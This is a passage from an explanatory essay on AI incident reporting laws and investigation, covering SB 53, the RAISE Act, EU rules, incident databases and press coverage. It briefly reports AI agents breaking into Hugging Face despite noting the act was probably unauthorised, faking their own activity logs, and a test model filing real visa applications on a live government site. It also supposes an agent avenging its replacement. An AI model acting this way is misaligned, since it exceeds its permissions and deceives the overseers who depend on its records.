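A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's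 *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

New York's deadline is much shorter, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state brought some key definitions into line with California's. A faster deadline doesn't help with an incident that the law doesn't cover. From January 2027, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours. A year later it will add annual outside audits, which will check whether a company followed the required procedures but not whether its models are safe.

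The European rules are broader. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Within 60 days of resolving an incident, they must also send a final report on its root cause. These final reports are the closest thing AI has to accident reports, but developers write them themselves.

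The EU has postponed its separate duties for high-risk systems, which include some hiring tools. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. A high-risk hiring system on the market before the new date will be exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it.

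No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to report incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. The company had itself reported this to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and asked a Pentagon official to design a process for doing so. The guidance federal agencies published that week was voluntary.

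Congress had not filled the gap either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one with incident reporting and outside audits. In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A cyber review board modelled loosely on the NTSB had existed since 2022, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would be harder to dismantle if Congress wrote it into law.

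Even a good reporting law can take years to work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents it covered.

The best known of the public databases, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors check them, mostly against news articles. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, finds news articles automatically. Public databases are the only AI arrangements in the table that let everybody see each case, but their editors can't demand a company's records. If several newspapers repeat the same mistake, the database will probably contain it too. The number of entries also rises when journalists become more interested in AI, so it is a poor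 measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

### A false story about a waterworks

Suppose that a corroded valve at a California waterworks begins to leak chlorine gas at 3.10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. An AI agent that only schedules maintenance records the leak at 3.14. A contractor's colleague jokes that the agent was taking revenge. The contractor believes it and posts an alarming story that day, claiming that the agent released the gas and injured a technician because it had learned that the managers planned to replace it.

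By Wednesday ten million people have seen the post. The agent's developer denies the story but won't publish the logs, because they contain details of the waterworks' security. On Thursday a state assembly member announces a bill to ban AI agents from water systems.

If the story were true, SB 53 would give the developer 15 days to report a loss of control that injured someone. Since the story is false, the developer files nothing. The lack of a report is mild evidence against the story, because a company that failed to report a real incident would risk a fine of up to $1 million. But the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, so journalists and the public can't check whether one exists. An official could choose to say that none has arrived.

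A worried resident could report the leak through the state's online portal, which is open to the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but says only that it "may" review the public's. New York's law makes the same distinction, according to a summary by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. New York also gives developers a shorter deadline to report, but journalists still couldn't see what had been filed.

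SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. That ban could apply to a company that invented a disaster for publicity or covered up a real danger, but it doesn't apply to the contractor.

If the waterworks were in Europe, the AI Office might be able to demand the logs and inspect the developer's premises, provided the same company had made both the agent and the model it runs on. The office could then find out what happened, but it wouldn't have to publish its findings.

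An editor adds the story to an incident database, citing three newspapers, and adds the developer's denial the next day. The entry is labelled as an allegation, but anyone who counts the year's incidents without reading the entries will include it.

In California, the attorney general is the remaining hope for an independent check. He opened an investigation after the real break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose his successor's office obtains the valve and the logs and correctly announces in November that the leak came first. The finding would come too late to affect the bill, which the governor would have signed in October.

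An investigator with the NTSB's powers would have collected the valve and the logs on the Tuesday. By about 1 April, it would have published early facts, including the two times, 3.10 and 3.14. These wouldn't explain why the valve corroded, but they would be enough to disprove the revenge story before most of the votes on the bill. Legislators might still decide to keep AI agents out of waterworks, but they would at least be arguing about what agents can do there.

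A completely invented event would be harder for such a board to investigate. The NTSB starts work after an accident, but a simulation that never took place leaves no evidence to examine. To settle Hamilton's story, a board would have needed the authority to search military records and announce that it had found nothing.

### When a finding doesn't settle the matter

After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and the recorders that airliners have to carry. The evidence about an AI incident is mostly on the company's own computers, and even an honest company may hand over misleading records. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the July incident, so an investigator would have to check the logs against evidence the agents couldn't alter.

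The company can also decide what outsiders may ask, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said the investigators "did a good job" but hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation. Readers could easily mistake a thorough report on the agents for a finding that the company was not at fault. An investigator who has to negotiate access can prevent this only by saying prominently what was off limits, as METR did.

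State regulators depend on outsiders too. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify that companies comply and for relying on press reports and whistleblowers. This is awkward when a press story is in doubt, because reporters look to the state to confirm what happened and it depends on them to find problems.

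*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws, but says California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Few people can judge such information, and they change jobs often. By the time the study appeared, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers was at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the study, but anyone looking for a reason to distrust an official finding would notice them.

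Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report might reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it, and companies may write more frankly if their rivals can't read what they submit. NASA's system also depends on confidentiality, but it withholds the identities of the people involved and publishes what happened. California plans to publish far less. Anonymity will also be difficult there, because so few companies build the most powerful models that a detailed summary would often identify the company. A vague summary would protect the company but let people imagine something worse than what happened.

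More openness doesn't guarantee that everyone will believe an investigation's findings, but the findings can still guide policy if regulators accept them. In November 1996, Pierre Salinger, a former White House press secretary, announced that a Navy missile had shot down flight 800, citing a document that had already been circulating on the internet. The NTSB spent four years on the case and rebuilt much of the aircraft, yet in 2014 it was still rejecting a petition to reopen the investigation. The FAA made its rule about fuel tanks despite the continuing doubts.

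### How reporters describe an incident

Most people will read a news story about an AI incident and never see the official finding, so the wording of the first reports matters. In September 2026 the Associated Press warned journalists that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." It advised them to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect.

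Anika Collier Navaroli's Columbia Journalism Review column *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* supports this advice. She compares OpenAI's agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password from an earlier holiday, but nobody would say the child had escaped containment. She argues that journalists who borrow companies' humanlike descriptions of their products help hide the people who designed them and are responsible for their flaws.

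Some evidence supports her concern about responsibility. In a 2020 study of art made with AI, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing the software as an agent instead of a tool changed how people divided credit and responsibility among those involved. Although the study was about art rather than hacking, it is reasonable to expect that the phrase "AI goes rogue" draws some attention away from the company that ran the test.

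The comparison with the child also has a weakness. A parent would want to know whether the child had used the password to get into a stranger's computer and whether the child had realised this was wrong. A reporter who avoids every humanlike word might leave out the agents' notes that the attack was probably unauthorised, which are among the most important facts about the incident. The reporter can instead say what the agents wrote and what they did next, without claiming to know what they wanted.

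The Associated Press's questions, besides their bearing on anthropomorphism, also help check a story's claims. Anyone who had asked who built Hamilton's simulation and how well the drone performed in it would have had trouble getting an answer.
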